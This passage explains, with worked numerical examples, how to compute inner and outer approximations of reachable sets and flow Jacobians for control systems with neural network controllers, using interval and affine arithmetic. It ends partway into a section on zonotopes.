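# Computing outer approximations of reachable sets and their Jacobians for systems with neural network controllers

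## What is computed when a controlled system is followed over a set of states?

Reachability analysis, a part of control theory and formal verification, studies which states a system can reach from a given range of starting conditions. A state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as its positions and velocities. Engineers use the analysis to prove that a car or an aircraft stays out of dangerous states wherever it starts in that range. They increasingly need such proofs for systems in which a neural network is the controller, the component that turns measurements into commands. Eric Goubault and Sylvie Putot, computer scientists at the École Polytechnique in France, developed a method that bounds both the states and their derivatives, which measure how strongly the states respond to changes in the starting point, the inputs and the disturbances. *RINO* (2022)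 describes the tool that implements this method.

### A car that keeps its distance

Adaptive cruise control is a small example with all the necessary parts. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe it in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the results of a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. Two cars drive one behind the other. Each has a position p, a velocity v and an acceleration α, which obey

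p' = v,  v' = α,  α' = −2α + 2c − 0.0001v²,

where the prime means the rate of change over time and c is the commanded acceleration. The lead car suddenly slows down, with c = −2. In the car behind, a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons chooses c anew every 0.1 seconds, from the speeds and the distance among other things. The lead car starts somewhere between positions 90 and 110 with a velocity between 32 and 32.2, the follower between 10 and 11 with a velocity between 30 and 30.2. For the next 5 seconds the gap has to stay above 10 plus 1.4 times the follower's velocity. It starts between 79 and 100, and the requirement at that moment is about 52, so there is some room to lose.

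A simulation integrates the equations numerically from one starting state and gives the smallest gap for that state alone. Four starting quantities are uncertain, so a grid of only 100 values for each takes 100 million runs, and the starting states between the grid points remain unchecked.

Platzer and Clarke (2007) proved in *The Image Computation Problem in Hybrid Systems Model Checking* that an algorithm cannot establish safety, however many runs it makes, if it can only evaluate the system's motion at individual points. In their proof, an algorithm tests a harmless function at finitely many points and answers "safe". There is always a polynomial that matches this function at every tested point, and in every derivative the algorithm evaluated there, but rises into the unsafe region between two of those points. The algorithm gets the same values for both functions, so it wrongly answers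 "safe" for the polynomial too. The result holds even if the algorithm is allowed a large error tolerance.

A known bound on the derivative extends results from tested starting positions to the positions between them. Suppose the safety margin changes by at most 3 for each unit of change in the starting position, and that runs started every 0.1 units all keep a margin of at least 0.5. Every start in between is within 0.05 of a tested one, so its margin is at least 0.5 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.35. The bound has to hold over the whole set of starts, so evaluating derivatives only at sample points is not enough. Platzer and Clarke turn this argument into a procedure that approximates the motion to any chosen accuracy. They also show that if very large derivatives are unlikely, a dense enough grid gives the right answer with probability close to one. This is a good reason to simulate, but it is not a proof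 of safety.

The alternative is to propagate the whole set of initial states at once, computing at each moment a region that provably contains every run. All four tools in the 2026 competition proved the cruise controller safe this way, taking between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds. The fastest, immrax, modeled the network as acting continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds. Simulation is still useful for disproving safety, since a single unsafe run is enough. CORA, another of the four, usually simulates random runs first. If one violates the requirement, CORA computes a rigorous enclosure of that run to check that the violation isn't just numerical error.

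### The flow and the reachable set

A discrete-time system moves in steps:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)).

Here x is the state, u stands for the inputs, which someone or something chooses, and w for the disturbances, such as wind, which nobody chooses. A continuous-time system follows a differential equation instead,

x'(t) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)),  x(0) = x₀,

whose right-hand side f is the vector field. In a closed loop a controller computes some of the components of u from x; a neural controller typically does so at fixed intervals and holds its output in between.

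The *solution flow* φ(t; x₀, u, w) gives the state at time t as a function of the starting state, the inputs and the disturbances. In discrete time it is f applied repeatedly, so the state after two steps is f(f(x₀, u(0), w(0)), u(1), w(1)). In continuous time it is the solution of the differential equation, which has no known formula for most nonlinear f. The definition requires that exactly one solution exists over the period of interest.

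Let X₀, U and W be the sets of allowed starting states, inputs and disturbances. The *reachable set* at time t contains every state the system can then be in:

R(t) = { φ(t; x₀, u, w) : x₀ ∈ X₀, u ∈ U, w ∈ W }.

The reachable set at time t is the image of the flow, the set of values the flow takes over the allowed arguments. The union of these sets over all times up to t is the *flowpipe*. A safety proof needs the flowpipe, since two cars that are well apart after 5 seconds may have touched after 3.

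An *outer approximation*, or enclosure, is a computed set that provably contains R(t). An *inner approximation* is a computed set that provably lies inside it. Goubault and Putot (2019), in *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems*, show what each is good for with a simpler car, one that drives itself to position 1:

x' = v,  v' = −Kp(x − 1) − Kd·v.

The starting position lies in [−0.1, 0.1] and the starting velocity in [0, 0.1]. The designer knows only that the gain Kp lies in [1.95, 2.05] and the gain Kd in [2.95, 3.05]. The outer flowpipe over 5 seconds does not touch the region x ≥ 1, so no allowed run reaches or overshoots the target position. If the forbidden region is instead x ≥ 0.95 within the first 4 seconds, the inner approximation overlaps it, so some allowed run certainly enters it.

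If an outer approximation touches the unsafe region, the system may actually be able to reach that region, or the enclosure may be too loose. One difficult case in the 2026 competition is a spacecraft docking under neural control. The simulated runs look stable, but CORA's enclosure grows extremely large over the 40 seconds of the manoeuvre, and JuliaReach succeeded only after halving the range of starting velocities.

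### The Jacobian of the flow

The *Jacobian of the flow*, also known as the sensitivity matrix, holds the partial derivatives of the state at time t with respect to everything uncertain:

J(t) = ( ∂φ/∂x₀  ∂φ/∂u  ∂φ/∂w ).

The Jacobian has one row for each component of the state and one column for each component of the starting state, the inputs and the disturbances. For the car with uncertain gains, it is a 2-by-4 matrix with columns for the starting position, the starting velocity, Kp and Kd. Inputs that vary over time need more columns. In discrete time, the input at each step has its own columns. In continuous time, a signal has infinitely many values, so when Goubault and Putot compute inner approximations, they restrict the signal to a polynomial on each time interval and differentiate with respect to the coefficients.

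This matrix differs from the Jacobian of the vector field, which holds the derivatives of f. For example, the scalar equation x' = ax has a field whose derivative with respect to x is a at all times. Its flow is φ(t; x₀) = e^(at)·x₀, whose derivative with respect to x₀ is e^(at). For a = −1, the field's derivative is −1, but the flow's derivative after 2 seconds is 0.135, so two runs that start a distance 1 apart end up 0.135 apart. For positive a, the runs separate exponentially, and Platzer and Clarke use this equation to show that a general error bound cannot avoid exponential growth.

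The field and the flow also have different derivatives with respect to a constant input u. For x' = ax + u, the field's derivative is always 1. The flow's derivative is (e^(at) − 1)/a, which is 0 at time 0 because the input has not yet affected the state. When a = −1, it reaches 0.865 after 2 seconds.

The same thing happens in the self-driving car. With Kp = 2 and Kd = 3, the field's derivative of x' with respect to x is 0 throughout, but the derivative of the position at time t with respect to the starting position is 2e^(−t) − e^(−2t). This is about 0.60 after one second and 0.013 after five, by which time the controller has removed almost all of the starting error. An enclosure of J(t) over the whole set of starts, inputs and disturbances gives the derivative bound that sampling lacked. Goubault and Putot also derive their inner approximations from this enclosure.

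### Interval arithmetic and where it loses precision

The basic tool for computing with sets is interval arithmetic, which Ramon Moore brought to differential equations in the 1960s. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005) set out the rules in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*. An interval takes the place of each number:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

[a, b] · [c, d] = [smallest, largest] of ac, ad, bc and bd

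A program rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, so the interval still contains the true value after rounding. Replacing each operation in a function's formula with its interval version gives the *natural interval extension*, whose result always contains the function's image over the input intervals. For a state with several components, the result is a box with one interval per component.

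The result can also contain values that the expression never takes. Over the interval [0, 1], the expression x − x evaluates to [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], although the true value is always 0. The subtraction rule treats the two occurrences of x as if they could vary independently, which is called the *dependency problem*. Neher and colleagues give a less artificial example. The function x/(1 + x) over [1, 2] has the image [1/2, 2/3], but interval arithmetic returns [1/3, 1]. Rewriting the function as 1 − 1/(1 + x), where x appears only once, gives the exact image.

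Feedback makes the loss compound. Take x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) with the controller u = −0.5x, so that x halves at every step. A program that computes the interval for u and then adds it to the interval for x goes from [−1, 1] to [−1, 1] + [−0.5, 0.5] = [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps it has about [−57.7, 57.7], while the true set is roughly [−0.001, 0.001]. Simplifying the formula to 0.5x fixes the problem in this example, but a neural network cannot be simplified this way. Goubault and Putot instead use affine forms, which record the unknowns that different quantities share.

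Using boxes causes a separate overestimation, even when no variable occurs twice, because the dynamics rarely map a box to another box with sides parallel to the axes. For example, Neher and colleagues rotate the square [0, √2] × [0, √2] by 45 degrees. The smallest box around the result, [0, 2] × [−1, 1], has twice the square's area. The next step has to start from that box, so the computation includes trajectories that did not start in the original set. This growth of the enclosure through repeated covering is called the *wrapping effect*.

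Moore's classic illustration is the system x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁, whose flow rotates the plane and returns every point to its starting position after one full turn. Suppose we start with a box of width 0.1, as Neher and colleagues do, and enclose the rotated box in a new one after every 45 degrees. Each new box is √2 times as wide as the last, so after a full turn the width is 1.6, sixteen times too large. Shorter steps increase the error. Sixteen steps of 22.5 degrees widen the box by a factor of about 72, and as the steps shrink the factor approaches e^(2π), about 535.

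The computed intervals can widen even when the system is damped. For linear steps x(k+1) = A·x(k), all runs die out if the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) explains that the interval widths depend instead on the spectral radius of |A|, the matrix of absolute values. For a 45-degree turn combined with a 10% shrinkage, the spectral radius is 0.9 for A and 1.27 for |A|, so each run shrinks by a tenth per step while the boxes grow by about a quarter.

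### Why not compute the exact set?

For a linear system without inputs or disturbances, the flow multiplies the state by a matrix, so a starting box becomes a skewed box that a program can describe by its edges. For nonlinear systems, the flow generally has no formula and the image of a box has curved sides. Goubault and Putot state in their lecture slides, *Set-based methods for the analysis of dynamical systems*, that the reachable sets of such systems are not computable in general. For hybrid automata, which mix continuous motion with switches between modes, Collins (2011) recalls in *Semantics and Computability of the Evolution of Hybrid Systems* that no algorithm can decide in general whether one state is reachable from another. The main exception is timed automata, whose continuous variables are only clocks.

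For systems without inputs or disturbances, *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes any tolerance ε and returns finitely many boxes that cover the reachable set and stay within ε of it in each coordinate. The algorithm assumes that a solution exists from every starting point, and it may have to split the starting set into many pieces.

Most work on larger systems uses simple shapes to limit computation. According to *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025), simulation-based methods and Hamilton–Jacobi methods, which solve a partial differential equation over the state space, scale exponentially with the number of state variables, while many methods that propagate sets scale polynomially. The cruise-control example has six state variables and the competition's quadrotor has twelve. Simple shapes are less precise, however. Convex ones are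 especially loose when the true reachable set is nonconvex or irregular, according to *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025).

Given f, with or without a neural network inside it, and the sets X₀, U and W, the problem is to compute two enclosures for each time of interest. The first is a set that contains φ(t; x₀, u, w) for every allowed x₀, u and w. The second is a matrix of intervals that contains J(t) for the same x₀, u and w. Goubault and Putot need both enclosures in discrete and continuous time. Natural interval extensions would give valid enclosures for simple discrete systems, but dependency and wrapping would soon make many of them too wide to prove anything.

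## Why is the Jacobian needed as well as the reachable set?

An outer approximation of the reachable set can prove that a system is safe, but proving that it is unsafe requires an inner approximation. Bounds on the Jacobian of the flow, combined with an enclosure of a single trajectory, give one. The bounds also separate the effects of the inputs from those of the disturbances, so a program can compute which states a controller can still reach under worst-case disturbances.

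If the outer approximation overlaps the unsafe region but the inner approximation does not, we cannot tell whether the system can reach that region. Goubault and Putot suggest treating a large gap between the two approximations as a sign of lost precision and refining the computation, for example with smaller time steps.

*Inner- and outer-approximation of general quantified expressions*, a set of lecture slides by Goubault and Putot, compares outer and inner approximations for the system x₁' = x₂, x₂' = u·x₂² − x₁, where a neural network with three layers of 20 neurons chooses u. The system must keep x₁ below 1. The outer approximation crosses this bound, which could be a false alarm, but the inner approximation crosses it too, so the system violates the requirement.

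### Bounds from one value and the derivative

Take a differentiable function f on an interval with centre c and radius r, which is half the width. Suppose that |f'| lies between m and M on the whole interval. By the mean-value theorem, f(x) = f(c) + f'(ξ)(x − c) for some ξ between c and x. Since x is at most r away from c, f(x) is at most M·r away from f(c), which gives an outer approximation:

range of f ⊆ [f(c) − M·r, f(c) + M·r].

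The lower bound m gives an inner one. If m is positive, the derivative never vanishes, so f either rises throughout the interval or falls throughout. Say it rises. At the right end f is then at least f(c) + m·r, and at the left end it is at most f(c) − m·r. A continuous function takes every value in between, so

[f(c) − m·r, f(c) + m·r] ⊆ range of f.

For f(x) = x² − x on [2, 3], the centre value is f(2.5) = 3.75, the radius is 0.5, and the derivative 2x − 1 lies in [3, 5]. The lower derivative bound gives the inner approximation 3.75 ± 3 × 0.5 = [2.25, 5.25], and the upper bound gives the outer approximation 3.75 ± 5 × 0.5 = [1.25, 6.25]. The exact range is [2, 6]. Natural interval arithmetic, which doesn't use the derivative, gives [4, 9] − [2, 3] = [1, 7]. This is looser than the outer approximation above, and the method provides no inner approximation.

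Goubault and Putot (2021), in *Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems*, state the result for several variables. Let [a, b] enclose the value of f at the centre of the box, and let mᵢ and Mᵢ bound the absolute value of the i-th partial derivative. Then

[b − Σ mᵢrᵢ, a + Σ mᵢrᵢ] ⊆ range of f ⊆ [a − Σ Mᵢrᵢ, b + Σ Mᵢrᵢ].

The bounds on the i-th derivative can be a little tighter than bounds over the whole box, because the variables before the i-th can stay at their centre values.

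To apply this to a control system, let f be one component of the flow at time t, as a function of the starting state, the inputs and the disturbances. An enclosure of the trajectory from the centre gives [a, b], and an enclosure of one row of J(t) gives the derivative bounds. Standard outer methods compute both. The inner set stays valid despite rounding, because wider enclosures only make it smaller. The program computes the inner set at each time from these enclosures rather than from earlier inner sets, so it can be empty at one time and non-empty later.

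With one variable, the inner approximation shrinks to a point when the derivative bounds contain 0. On [0, 1], the derivative of x² − x runs from −1 to 1, so m = 0 and only the centre value −0.25 remains. The function falls and then rises, so −0.25 is the minimum of its true range, [−0.25, 0], and no wider interval centred there fits inside that range. The approximation also shrinks to a point if the bounds are loose enough to contain 0 when the true derivative is never 0. With several variables, a variable with mᵢ = 0 adds no width to the approximation, but those with mᵢ > 0 still do.

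A poor enclosure of the centre value can make the inner approximation empty. Suppose that in the example on [2, 3] we know only that f(2.5) lies in [2, 5.5]. The formula then gives [5.5 − 1.5, 2 + 1.5] = [4, 3.5], which is empty because its lower end is above its upper end. In general, the interval is empty when b − a exceeds 2Σ mᵢrᵢ. Goubault and Putot print the upper bounds Mᵢ in this condition, but their formula requires the lower bounds mᵢ.

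The inner approximation comes from Alexandre Goldsztejn's work on modal intervals, which attach "for all" or "there exists" to each interval. A backward interval such as [3, 2] marks a change of quantifier, and Kaucher arithmetic, from 1980, extends addition and multiplication to such intervals. For x² − x, subtracting the centre 2.5 from [3, 2] gives [0.5, −0.5]. Goubault and Putot multiply this by the derivative bounds [3, 5] to get [1.5, −1.5], then add the function's value at the centre, 3.75, to get [5.25, 2.25].

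The multiplication rule uses the smaller derivative bound, 3, and a result with its endpoints reversed represents an inner approximation. If the derivative interval contains 0, the product is 0. Kaucher arithmetic also works directly on a formula, without derivatives, but only if each variable occurs once. The mean-value version also works when variables occur more than once.

### Inputs against disturbances

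When f depends on a disturbance w and an input u, its *robust range* is the set of all values z such that, for each allowed w, some allowed u gives f(w, u) = z.

Goubault and Putot, in *Robust under-approximations and application to reachability of non-linear control systems with disturbances*, derive bounds on it by splitting f into two parts. One is the value of f with the input held at its centre, which depends only on w. The other is the change that the input makes. Suppose the first part covers [A₁, A₂] as w varies, and the input can add anything in [B₁, B₂] whatever w is. A value z is then in the robust range if z − α lies in [B₁, B₂] for every α in [A₁, A₂], which means

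A₂ + B₁ ≤ z ≤ A₁ + B₂.

The width of this interval is the input's width minus the disturbance's width. If the disturbance has the larger effect, the interval is empty.

The derivative bounds supply both widths. Let e and E be the sums of mᵢrᵢ and Mᵢrᵢ over the inputs, and d and D the same sums over the disturbances. An inner approximation has to assume the weakest input and the strongest disturbance, and an outer approximation the reverse:

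[b − e + D, a + e − D] ⊆ robust range ⊆ [a − E + d, b + E − d].

Consider z = u² − 2w with u and w both in [2, 3]. The centre value is 1.25. The derivative with respect to u lies in [4, 6], so e = 2 and E = 3. The derivative with respect to w is always −2, so d = D = 1. For a given w, varying u gives every value of z in [4 − 2w, 9 − 2w]. The values of z that can be reached for every w form the exact robust range, [0, 3].

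| Range of u² − 2w on [2, 3]² | Inner | Exact | Outer |
|---|---|---|---|
| u and w both free | [−1.75, 4.25] | [−2, 5] | [−2.75, 5.25] |
| robust against w | [0.25, 2.25] | [0, 3] | [−0.75, 3.25] |

The quality of the approximations depends on where the program evaluates the derivatives. For the product z = w·u with w in [3, 5] and u in [1, 3], the exact robust range is [5, 9]. Using derivative bounds over the whole box, Goubault and Putot got an inner approximation of only the point 8 and an outer approximation of [4, 12]. Their later theorem needs the derivative with respect to w only at the centre of u, where it is exactly 2. This improves the inner approximation to [7, 9] and the outer one to [5, 11].

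The definition of the robust range puts the disturbance first, so the input may depend on it. To reach z = 1 in the example above, the input has to be √(1 + 2w), which is 2.24 for w = 2 and 2.65 for w = 3, so no single u works for every w. In the usual game formulation the input comes first, and one input has to work against all disturbances. This is the right requirement if the controller cannot observe the disturbances. In 2019 Goubault and Putot could handle that order only by trying a finite number of inputs one at a time.

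The definition is even looser for signals that vary over time, because the whole input signal and the starting state may both depend on the whole disturbance signal, including its future. A real controller has information only about the past, so it may be unable to reach some states in the robust reachable set.

The robust reachable set is the ordinary (maximal) reachable set if all inputs are free, and the minimal reachable set if all are disturbances. A single enclosure of the Jacobian gives bounds for every mix of free inputs and disturbances. In an example with a cannon, the disturbance is the mass of the shell, which ranges from 11 to 15. The robust inner approximation contains every height from 3 to 4 at all times between 0.75 and 1 seconds, so whatever the mass, each of those points can be hit with some initial speed and angle.

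However, the minimal set can miss an unsafe region that the system enters under every disturbance, because it includes only states that can be reached under all of them. Goubault and Putot return to the car that drives itself to position 1, treating both gains as disturbances and x ≥ 0.95 within 4 seconds as the unsafe region. The outer approximation of the minimal set contains no state in this region, and they conclude that some pair of gains keeps the car out of it from every start. That does not follow, because different gains can take the car to different states inside the region. Solving the equations confirms that they do, since even the slowest gains, Kp = 1.95 and Kd = 3.05, take a car that starts at rest at position 0 to 0.955 after 4 seconds.

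### From single components to a joint set

So far f has had a single component. When f has several, the box formed from their outer approximations contains the whole image, but the box formed from their inner approximations may include points outside it. For example, each component of (x, x) on [−1, 1] covers [−1, 1], but the image is only a diagonal of the square. The corner (1, −1) is not in the image because x would have to be 1 and −1 at once.

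Goubault and Putot avoid such conflicts by assigning each input to exactly one component. For two inputs and two components, they require that

- for every z₁ in its interval and every x₂, some x₁ gives f₁(x₁, x₂) = z₁, and
- for every z₂ in its interval and every x₁, some x₂ gives f₂(x₁, x₂) = z₂.

Each of these is a robust range in which the other component's input acts as a disturbance. The two conditions are enough to show that f reaches a given target (z₁, z₂). The required x₁ is a function g₁(x₂), and the required x₂ is a function g₂(x₁). Goldsztejn showed that these functions can be chosen to be continuous if f consists of ordinary operations such as sums, products, sines and exponentials. The map from (x₁, x₂) to (g₁(x₂), g₂(x₁)) is then a continuous map from the input box into itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. Both equations hold at that point, so f reaches (z₁,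 z₂).

Their example is

f₁ = 5x₁² + x₂² − 2x₁x₂ − 4,  f₂ = x₁² + 5x₂² − 2x₁x₂ − 4,

with both inputs in [0.9, 1.1]. At the centre both components are 0. The derivative of f₁ with respect to x₁ lies in [6.8, 9.2], and the one with respect to x₂ in [−0.4, 0.4]. Taken alone, f₁ has the inner approximation ±0.1 × 6.8 = [−0.68, 0.68], and so has f₂ by symmetry. For the joint box, x₁ goes to f₁ and x₂ counts as a disturbance, which costs 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The box [−0.64, 0.64]² therefore lies inside the image. The opposite assignment gives nothing, because the derivatives it relies on contain 0.

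The same argument covers any number of components, as long as there are at least as many free inputs. Real disturbances are not assigned to any component. With m inputs and n components there are nᵐ possible assignments, too many to try in larger systems. Goubault and Putot (2023), in *Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems*, recommend using sensitivity to assign each input to a component it strongly affects.

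Sometimes every assignment fails. For

f₁ = 2x₁² − x₁x₂ − 1,  f₂ = x₁² + x₂² − 2

on the same inputs, x₁ and x₂ affect f₂ equally strongly. Whichever input f₂ gets, the other can cancel it, and the inner box is empty. The remedy is preconditioning: multiply f by an invertible matrix C, find an inner box for C·f, and map the box back with the inverse of C. The result is a skewed box inside the image of f. A good choice for C is the inverse of the Jacobian at the centre of its bounds, because each component of C·f then depends mainly on one input.

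Here the central Jacobian has the rows (3, −1) and (2, 2). Multiplying f by the inverse of this matrix, C, gives a function whose diagonal derivatives are 1.25x₁ − 0.25x₂, which lies in [0.85, 1.15], and 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂, which lies in [0.9, 1.1]. Both off-diagonal derivatives are 0.25(x₂ − x₁), which is at most 0.05 in absolute value. The inner box for C·f is therefore [−0.08, 0.08] × [−0.085, 0.085]. When mapped back, this box covers about two thirds of the area of the true image.

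Preconditioning cannot help if the image has almost no area. In the neural-network loop from the lecture slides, sampled states gather close to a curve over time, so a joint inner approximation of (x₁, x₂) is hard to find. The inner approximation of x₁ alone is still enough to refute the requirement.

### Tighter bounds from the same function

The mean-value bounds use a single pair m and M for the whole input box, so they are loose if the derivative varies a lot. Cutting the box into pieces can tighten them, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The inner approximations of the pieces may also leave gaps, and filling the gaps would add states that the system may not reach.

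Goubault and Putot instead divide the box into nested rings around the centre, bound the derivatives separately on each ring and add up the contributions, much as a quadrature formula approximates an integral. The amount of computation grows only linearly with the number of rings. For x² − x on [2, 3], take the inner part [2.25, 2.75], where the derivative lies in [3.5, 4.5], and the rest, where it lies in [3, 5]. Each part accounts for 0.25 of the box's radius of 0.5. The inner approximation grows from 3.75 ± 1.5 to 3.75 ± 1.625, and the outer one shrinks from 3.75 ± 2.5 to 3.75 ± 2.375. As rings are added, the two approximations approach [2, 5.5] and [1.5, 6]. Neither reaches the exact range [2, 6], because every result is symmetric about the centre value 3.75.

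The inner approximation requires that the derivative not change sign, a condition the published formula omits. For x² on [−1, 1] with two rings, |f'| is at least 1 on the outer ring, and the formula returns [−0.5, 0.5] as an inner approximation, even though x² is never negative. Using rings tightens the approximation when the derivative varies in size, but doesn't make it valid when the derivative changes sign.

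A second-order expansion also tightens the bounds, which need not be symmetric. It writes f as a linear part, whose range is easy to compute exactly, plus a remainder that contains the second derivative. For the inner approximation, the remainder acts like a disturbance that shrinks the range of the linear part. For f(x) = x³ + x² + x + 1 on [−1/4, 1/4], the linear part 1 + x covers [0.75, 1.25], and the remainder x²(3ξ + 1), for some ξ in the interval, lies in [0, 0.109]. This gives the inner approximation [0.859, 1.25], while the exact range is [0.797, 1.328].

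For comparison, Goubault and Putot report [0.875, 1.125] for the mean-value method. Part of that difference comes from evaluating the derivative in plain interval arithmetic, which gives a lower bound of 0.5. Using the true minimum, 0.6875, widens the mean-value result to [0.828, 1.172], which is still narrower than the second-order result. In one of their two-dimensional examples, the preconditioned mean-value method produced no joint inner set, while ten rings and the second-order method produced sets of nearly the same size. For a flow, the second-order method needs bounds on the second derivatives as well as on J(t).

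### Quantifiers in any order

Many control problems do not fit the pattern "for every disturbance there is an input". A controller may have access to the starting state but not the wind, or it may have to pass several waypoints and react in between. In 2023 Goubault and Putot extended the method to any sequence of "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃).

The rule starts from the centre value and works backwards from the last quantifier to the first, widening the interval for each ∃ and shrinking it for each ∀. For an inner approximation, it widens by the smallest possible effect of a variable and shrinks by the largest, and for an outer approximation it does the opposite. If the interval becomes empty at any stage, the result is empty. The rule is exact for affine functions with a single component and any number of variables.

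The lecture slides work through

g = x₁²/4 + (x₂ + 1)(x₃ + 2) + (x₃ + 3)²

with all variables in [−1, 1] and the order ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃. The centre value is 11. The absolute derivatives lie in [0, 0.5], [1, 3] and [4, 10]. The outer approximation is 11 ± (10 − 1 + 0.5) = [1.5, 20.5], and the inner one 11 ± (4 − 3 + 0) = [10, 12]. The exact set is [6, 16.25], so both are valid but rather loose. As with the robust range, it helps to hold later variables at their centre. The derivative with respect to x₂ is then exactly 2, and the bounds improve to [2.5, 19.5] and [9, 13].

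The backward rule also explains why a fixed input can rarely reach an exact state regardless of the disturbance. In the order ∃u ∀w, the disturbance comes last, so the rule has to shrink a single point, which leaves the empty set. Goubault and Putot therefore allow the system to reach the state at any time up to T, or to come within a small tolerance of it. Either relaxation adds an ∃ at the end, which gives the interval some width before the disturbance shrinks it.

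They apply the relaxation in time to a Dubins vehicle, a simple model of a car that moves at constant speed and steers by changing its heading. The speed is 1, the starting position x₀ lies in [−0.1, 0.1], and a disturbance changes the forward velocity by up to 0.01. They look for the positions x that the car can reach at some time within half a second, with a start and a steering rate that do not depend on the disturbance. The free choice of time contributes at least [0, 0.495]. Adding ±0.1 for the start and removing 0.005 at each end for the disturbance gives the inner approximation [−0.095, 0.590]. The outer approximation is [−0.1, 0.605]. Mathematica's exact quantifier elimination, applied to a polynomial approximation of the motion, gave [−0.1, 0.595] for this coordinate after about 25 seconds, but it ran out of time on all three coordinates together. The interval method needs only the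 central run and bounds on the Jacobian, not a polynomial approximation.

Alternating the quantifiers from one control step to the next can also describe a controller that reacts to past disturbances without knowing future ones. This works because inputs and disturbances are constant during each step, so the method quantifies over a finite list of numbers rather than arbitrary functions of time. The list can be long. A motion-planning problem with 104 variables and 51 alternations took 149 seconds.

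*Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control* (Goubault, Herath Mudiyanselage and Putot, 2026) replaces the exact target state with a target region. This avoids the difficulty with the self-driving car, since different disturbances may now lead to different states in the region. With a target region, one can also work backwards to find the starting states from which the system can reach it. This set of starting states can have several separate parts, and a single mean-value bound would find at most one of them.

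Their algorithm covers the search domain with boxes and tests whether every point in each box satisfies the constraint or no point does. If neither test succeeds, it cuts the box in half and tests each half, until the pieces are smaller than a chosen size. The tests reuse the bounds described above. To confirm that every point in a box X satisfies the constraint, the algorithm treats the points of X as disturbances and the points z of the target region as a final free choice, then computes an inner approximation of f − z. If this contains 0, f lands in the target for every point of X.

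One example is to find every x for which p² − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) stays within [−1/4, 1/4] for all p in [0, 1/4]. The solutions form three separate intervals, around 1, 2 and 3. For the box [17/18, 19/18], the inner approximation of the difference is about [−0.042, 0.073], which contains 0, so every x in the box is a solution.

In this example, about 6% of the domain stays undecided however finely the algorithm cuts x, because p still ranges over its full interval and keeps the derivative bounds loose. Cutting the ranges of the quantified variables helps, but a true statement can fail on every piece of an ∃ variable's range. For every x in [−1, 1] there is a y in [−1, 1] with x + y = 0, yet neither half of the range of y contains a suitable y for every x. For the confirming test, Goubault and colleagues therefore replace each piece of an ∃ variable's range by its midpoint. This leaves only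 ∀ variables, whose ranges the algorithm can cut freely. The undecided part then falls to 0.1% in one second. In a harder problem, finding the points that a moving robot arm's hand never comes near, it falls from 93% to 9%.

If the solutions form a curve or a single point, no box fits inside the solution set, so the algorithm can enclose the solutions but generally cannot confirm any of them.

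## How are sets of values and derivatives represented and propagated?

Interval arithmetic can enclose the values and derivatives needed for the mean-value bounds. However, the dependency problem often makes the enclosures too wide, especially for derivatives, whose formulas repeat variables even more than the original formulas do. Goubault and Putot mainly use affine arithmetic, which João Comba and Jorge Stolfi introduced in 1993.

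### Affine arithmetic

An affine form describes an uncertain quantity as

x = x₀ + x₁ε₁ + … + xₙεₙ.

The number x₀ is the centre. Each ε is an unknown in [−1, 1], and its coefficient gives the size of its effect on x. Several quantities can share the same unknown.

An interval [a, b] becomes the affine form (a + b)/2 + ((b − a)/2)·ε, where ε is a new symbol. An affine form x has the range [x₀ − r(x), x₀ + r(x)], where r(x) = |x₁| + … + |xₙ| is its radius.

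Sums and multiplications by known constants work coefficient by coefficient and are exact apart from rounding. For x in [0.9, 1.1], the form is 1 + 0.1ε₁, so x − x is exactly 0, while interval arithmetic gives [−0.2, 0.2]. In the feedback loop with u = −0.5x, the state goes from ε₁ to ε₁ − 0.5ε₁ = 0.5ε₁, so the computed range halves at every step, as the true range does.

A product keeps its linear part and puts the rest into a new unknown:

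x·y = x₀y₀ + Σ (x₀yᵢ + y₀xᵢ)εᵢ + r(x)·r(y)·ε_new.

The last term replaces (Σ xᵢεᵢ)(Σ yᵢεᵢ), which can never be larger than r(x)·r(y) in absolute value. For x·x the exact result is 1 + 0.2ε₁ + 0.01ε₁², and the formula turns it into 1 + 0.2ε₁ + 0.01ε₂, with the range [0.79, 1.21]. A square is never negative, so a slightly better rule replaces 0.01ε₁² by 0.005 + 0.005ε₂. This gives

x·x = 1.005 + 0.2ε₁ + 0.005ε₂,

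with the range [0.8, 1.21]. Plain intervals do better here, since [0.9, 1.1]·[0.9, 1.1] = [0.81, 1.21] is exact.

The affine form gives tighter bounds than intervals when the computation continues. For x² − x, interval arithmetic gives [0.81, 1.21] − [0.9, 1.1] = [−0.29, 0.31]. The affine result is 0.005 + 0.1ε₁ + 0.005ε₂, whose range [−0.1, 0.11] is close to the exact range [−0.09, 0.11].

In *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003) multiply x = 30 − 4ε₁ + 2ε₂ by y = 20 + 3ε₁ + ε₃, where each εᵢ lies in [−1, 1]. The terms −80ε₁ and 90ε₁ nearly cancel, which leaves 600 + 10ε₁ + 40ε₂ + 30ε₃ + 24ε₄, where 24ε₄ bounds the quadratic terms. This gives the range [496, 704]. Interval arithmetic ignores the shared ε₁ and gives [384, 864]. The exact range is [512, 675]. The paper gives its lower end as 528, but setting ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ to −1 gives 32 × 16 = 512.

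Affine forms improve more on interval arithmetic when the input range is narrow. For x(10 − x) on [3, 5], interval arithmetic returns [15, 35], which is five times as wide as the exact range [21, 25]. Stolfi and de Figueiredo point out that its result is still five times as wide as the exact range on [3.9, 4.1]. The affine product formula above overestimates the width by 50% on [3, 5] but by only 5% on [3.9, 4.1], because its error term shrinks with the square of the input width.

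### Zonotopes

A tuple of affine forms also describes which values can occur together. Take another example from Stolfi and de Figueiredo:

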